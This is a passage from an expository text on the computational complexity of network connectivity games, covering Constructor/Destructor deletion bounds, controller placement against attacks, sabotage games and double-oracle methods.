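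The remaining rules prevent cheating. Only two tape nodes are strong at any time, and they have to follow the head. An extra mark in the labels limits Constructor to one shift of these nodes between steps, so she can't move them back and forth forever instead of running the machine. Destructor has to delete the ordinary tape nodes. If he leaves three tape nodes in a row active, she can use a relabelling rule to give a strong node a special label that lets her create bridges freely.

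The deleted nodes serve as the machine's memory. If Destructor deletes a node every turn, the number of active nodes never grows, because Constructor creates or restores at most one per turn. But deleted tape nodes keep their labels, and a strong node can return and restore them when the head comes back.

This is why the game becomes decidable under either of two restrictions. If strong nodes can't move, deleted nodes never come back, so an algorithm can ignore them and consider only a finite number of active networks. That number can still be huge. Ten nodes allow 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to place the edges, before counting labels. If Constructor can't create ordinary nodes, she can add only a limited number of strong ones before Destructor has nothing left to delete, so the tape can't keep growing.

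In the case that was open in 2011, Constructor can move strong nodes and create ordinary ones but has no separate relabelling moves. The memory can still grow without limit, but the proof above does not work here because it relies on relabelling to punish Destructor for leaving tape nodes active. No later paper appears to have settled this case. Any answer is most likely in the extended version of *Connectivity Games over Dynamic Networks* from 2013 or in Radmacher's 2012 doctoral thesis on the same games. The other works known to cite the 2008 paper seem to be about different problems.

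### How many deletions Destructor needs

When Constructor can't create ordinary nodes, Grüner and colleagues can bound the length of the game. They assume that Destructor deletes a node on every turn. This does not weaken him, because if he skipped a turn, Constructor could skip hers too, and the network would be unchanged.

The proof uses the number of ordinary nodes. Each deletion lowers this number by one. Constructor can raise it only by moving a strong node onto a deleted one, which makes the node she moves from ordinary. After any other move, the number is one lower at the end of the round than at the start. It therefore never rises from one round to the next. If the network starts with n active nodes, s of them strong, the number can fall at most n − s times.

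Constructor can delay each fall by moving strong nodes from one deleted node to another. The supply of nodes is limited, so if she continues for long enough, one of the strong nodes must go round a loop of nodes that Destructor has deleted along the way. Its edges and labels are the same afterwards as before. If Destructor had needed to delete every node on that loop to avoid losing, Constructor could keep going round it forever, and he would have no winning strategy. So if he has one, at least one of those deletions was unnecessary, and he can go straight to the next deletion in his plan. By cutting out all such detours, he can win with at most

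s(2n − s)³

deletions. For the ring of six nodes with three strong ones, this gives 3 × 9³ = 2,187, although three deletions were enough. The limit is very loose, but it is polynomial, which is all the proof needs.

An algorithm can now try every line of play up to that length, one at a time. It stores only the line it is working on, so it needs polynomial memory, though checking all the lines may take exponential time. The same search works for the earlier games with a fixed number of rounds T, as long as T is polynomial in the size of the network.

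A similar argument about loops shows that when Constructor has to reconnect a network, can only move strong nodes, and there are no labels, she needs fewer than 2sn² moves if she can win at all. Here n includes the deleted nodes. The problem is still NP-hard because it includes the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some k nodes touch every edge of a graph. To turn this into a game, Grüner and colleagues represent each node of the graph as a deleted node and each edge as an ordinary node between its two ends. Constructor starts with k strong nodes next to the deleted ones, and she can connect the network only by moving them to deleted nodes that together touch every edge.

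### Placing controllers before a single attack

A game can be hard to solve even if each side moves only once, as in the controller-placement game of *Modelling Network Resilience*, by Gutowski, Junosza-Szaniawski and colleagues. The defender places k controllers, and the attacker removes up to ℓ nodes. The defender's score is the number of nodes that survive, meaning they remain and can still reach a controller.

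Suppose the defender has two controllers on the seven-node graph of two triangles joined through X, and the attacker removes one node. If the controllers are at B and E, one in each triangle, then whichever node the attacker removes, the other six survive. If they are at A and B, the attacker can remove A, and only B and C survive.

How hard it is to compute who wins depends on who moves first and what the other side knows. The table covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether some attack can disable at least a given number of nodes.

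| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find the best defence against a known attack | Linear time |
| Find the best attack on a known defence | NP-complete |
| Find an attack that does well against every defence | NP-complete |
| Find a defence that does well against every attack | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

The first task only requires finding the k largest components that the attack leaves. The attacker's task is harder because removing one node may cut off nothing unless the attacker also removes a second.

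Gutowski and colleagues use this dependence to show that the attacker's task is as hard as finding a clique. They start with any graph and add an edge between every pair of its nodes. They represent each original edge as an extra node linked to its two ends, and place a controller on every original node. The attacker can cut off an extra node only by removing both of its ends. An attacker who removes three nodes can therefore disable six, including three cut off, only if the three removed nodes formed a clique in the original graph. Nobody has a fast method for finding cliques, and a fast method for finding the best attack would provide one.

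The class Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. It includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE. Finding a defence that does well against every attack is harder to handle than an ordinary NP problem because even a correct answer is hard to check. Checking a proposed placement of controllers means showing that no attack defeats it, which requires solving the attacker's NP-complete problem. When the attacker moves first, an attack is easy to check because the defender's best reply can be computed in linear time, so that version is only NP-complete. It is hard even with a single controller, when the attacker must leave no component with more than about half the surviving nodes.

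If the attacker can see the controllers and remove at least as many nodes as there are controllers, every fixed placement scores zero. The defender then has to choose the placement at random, which makes the defender's task harder too. Finding the best placement against an attack chosen at random from a known list is NP-complete, because the same k controllers have to do well against several attacks. It is still unknown how hard it is to find the best random strategies for both sides.

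### Graphs that are easier to solve

Gutowski and colleagues found that an algorithm can compute the best attack on a known defence in polynomial time if the graph is an interval graph or has bounded treewidth. In an interval graph, each node represents a stretch of a line, and two nodes share an edge if their stretches overlap. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a ring, and n − 1 for a graph in which every pair of its n nodes shares an edge.

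For treewidth w, the algorithm takes time proportional to 3ʷ times a polynomial in the input size. The factor 3ʷ is 9 for a ring, about 59,000 for a treewidth of 10, and about 200 trillion for a treewidth of 30. The algorithm would work well on the power-law graph that Cartledge and Nelson apparently used, which was a tree. The treewidth of random graphs with an average degree of 4 grows with the number of nodes, so the algorithm soon becomes impractical for them.

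These results apply only to attacks on a known defence. On the same two kinds of graph, the problem of finding a defence that does well against every attack drops from Σ₂ᴾ to NP, and Gutowski and colleagues conjecture that it is solvable in polynomial time. The obvious extension of their algorithm, which would go through the graph piece by piece and choose attacks and defences together, fails because it would let the defender place later controllers in response to earlier attacks. In the game, the defender has to place all controllers before the attack.

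### What researchers can compute

Most games in the experiments have too many possible moves to search exhaustively. In Nagaraja and Anderson's network, the attacker has about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the first ten of 400 nodes. Simulating one game between a fixed attack profile and a fixed repair rule takes far less computation, but it doesn't show which side would win if both played as well as possible.

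Fixing the budget in advance can make a problem easier in theory. *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (2023) describes a sabotage game in which the runner tries to keep the cost of the journey below a limit. Deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete in general but takes polynomial time if the budget is fixed. Polynomial time can still be too long. An attacker who always removes ten nodes has roughly n¹⁰/10! options, which is polynomial in n but far too many to try on a network of 400 nodes.

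Researchers have applied the double-oracle method, which falls between simulation and exact solution, to the controller game. The method starts with a few strategies for each side and finds the equilibrium of that small game. It then adds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, and repeats this until neither side can improve. Unlike an empirical game with a fixed list of strategies, it gives an exact answer if it finishes and each best response is exact. But finding each best response is NP-complete in the controller game, and the list of strategies can become very long. For example, if 20 nodes are all connected to each other and each side chooses ten, the best randomized strategy has to include all 184,756 possible choices.

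Hardness results describe the worst cases, so they don't show that any particular network is difficult. A computer can solve many small games completely, and it can solve some large ones without searching through lines of play. For example, it can find κ or check Lehman's condition for the Shannon switching game in polynomial time.

For practical use, Grüner and colleagues suggest asking how many strong nodes a network needs to stay connected, rather than only who wins with a given number. They report that simple heuristics work well for this on various classes of network. The heuristics find a small number of strong nodes, though not always the smallest possible, and give Constructor a winning strategy that she can compute efficiently.
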